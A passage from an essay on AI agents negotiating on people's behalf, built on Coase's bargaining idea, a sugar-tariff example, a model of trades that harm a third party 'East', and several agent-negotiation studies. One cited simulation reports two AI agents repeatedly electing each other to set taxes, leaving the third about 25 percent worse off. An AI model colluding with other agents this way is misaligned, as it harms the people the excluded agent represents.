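The strongest argument for agent representatives concerns people who don't bargain at all today. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if negotiation cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining whenever one person's actions harmed another. In practice, finding everyone affected and agreeing on terms usually costs too much. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study by economists, predicts that AI agents will reduce these costs dramatically. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents a hopeful vision of society based on this idea, and Obadia (2026) used the idea as the basis for a research program at ARIA, a British government research agency.

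The sugar tariff shows why people might want AI agents to bargain for them. The tariff would bring ten growers $3 million in total and cost a million consumers $5 each. If each consumer paid $3.50, together they could offer the growers $3.5 million to give up the tariff, and everyone would be better off. No human organizer could arrange this cheaply, but a million agents might do it in an afternoon.

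However, even if agents made negotiation easy, an agent that served only its own user would refuse to pay, because its user would do better by letting others pay. Consumers wouldn't give ten cents to a campaign against the tariff for the same reason. The agents could make each contribution decisive by agreeing that the deal lapses unless every consumer signs, but then one agent that malfunctioned or refused to sign could block it.

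Agents could also make promises easier to trust. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game in which players may need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. Agents cooperated better when they could first negotiate a contract that software would enforce. Without contracts, they did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The player who needs help is much like East, who has nothing that North and South require. One type of contract let players promise part of their winnings, which gave that player something to offer.

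Having an agent doesn't by itself solve East's problem. In one simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025), three agents elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. All three could vote and publish a platform with almost no effort, but two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

Cheaper negotiation can even increase the externality of trades. Suppose it costs North and South c each to negotiate a swap, and each again gains H from one project and loses 2 from the other. They trade only if

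H − 2 > c.

If the cost of negotiating, c, falls from 1 to 0, the traders also begin to swap when H is between 2 and 3. The cost had been blocking these swaps, which help the traders least. Each trader gains at most 1 from a new swap, while East still loses 4, so each swap lowers total welfare by at least 2.

A rule that nobody may impose a loss on East without compensating her would protect her. North and South's joint gain covers East's loss only if H is at least 4, the point at which the swap stops lowering total welfare. AI agents would make such a rule more practical because they could easily negotiate, find everyone who would lose, and settle the payments. Without the rule, East would have to pay North and South to drop their plans, and they might propose projects they didn't want just to get paid.

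The rule would also give East a reason to exaggerate her losses. A trusted intermediary might help, since people may tell it things they would hide from each other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested an AI in this role with 344 people who negotiated the fictional sale of a web domain, and their results improved. But a sale between two people has no outsider like East, and the intermediary can't check whether she is exaggerating. Compensation in money also brings back the problem that a dollar matters more to a poor district than to a rich one.

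There is some evidence that agents can benefit people who don't use them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. When people could hand their turn to an agent, the group's total gains rose by about 8 percent of the maximum, though this could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Players who made their own offers in these games also did better. But a trade between two players never took chips from the third, so the game couldn't produce losses like East's.

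More people in that experiment wanted an agent that gave advice (44 percent) than one that acted for them (19 percent). But groups with advice gained almost nothing, because people often changed or ignored it. If citizens insist on checking every deal, negotiation will take up their time again.

Millions of agents couldn't all join one discussion, so Anthis and colleagues suggest dividing them into small committees that revise each other's proposals, and limiting how often each agent may speak. Speaking limits would reduce the advantage of long-winded agents. But whoever decided which agents sat on which committee, and in what order, would influence the result.

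The most ambitious proposals extend to those who can't speak for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, suggests agents for children, animals and future generations, as well as for minorities who keep losing elections. It also warns that people form their political views partly by arguing with each other, and could lose the habit if agents did it for them. People who haven't been born yet can't correct an agent that misjudges them, as an adult who noticed the error could, so whoever wrote the agent's instructions would decide how much those people are assumed to value a library.
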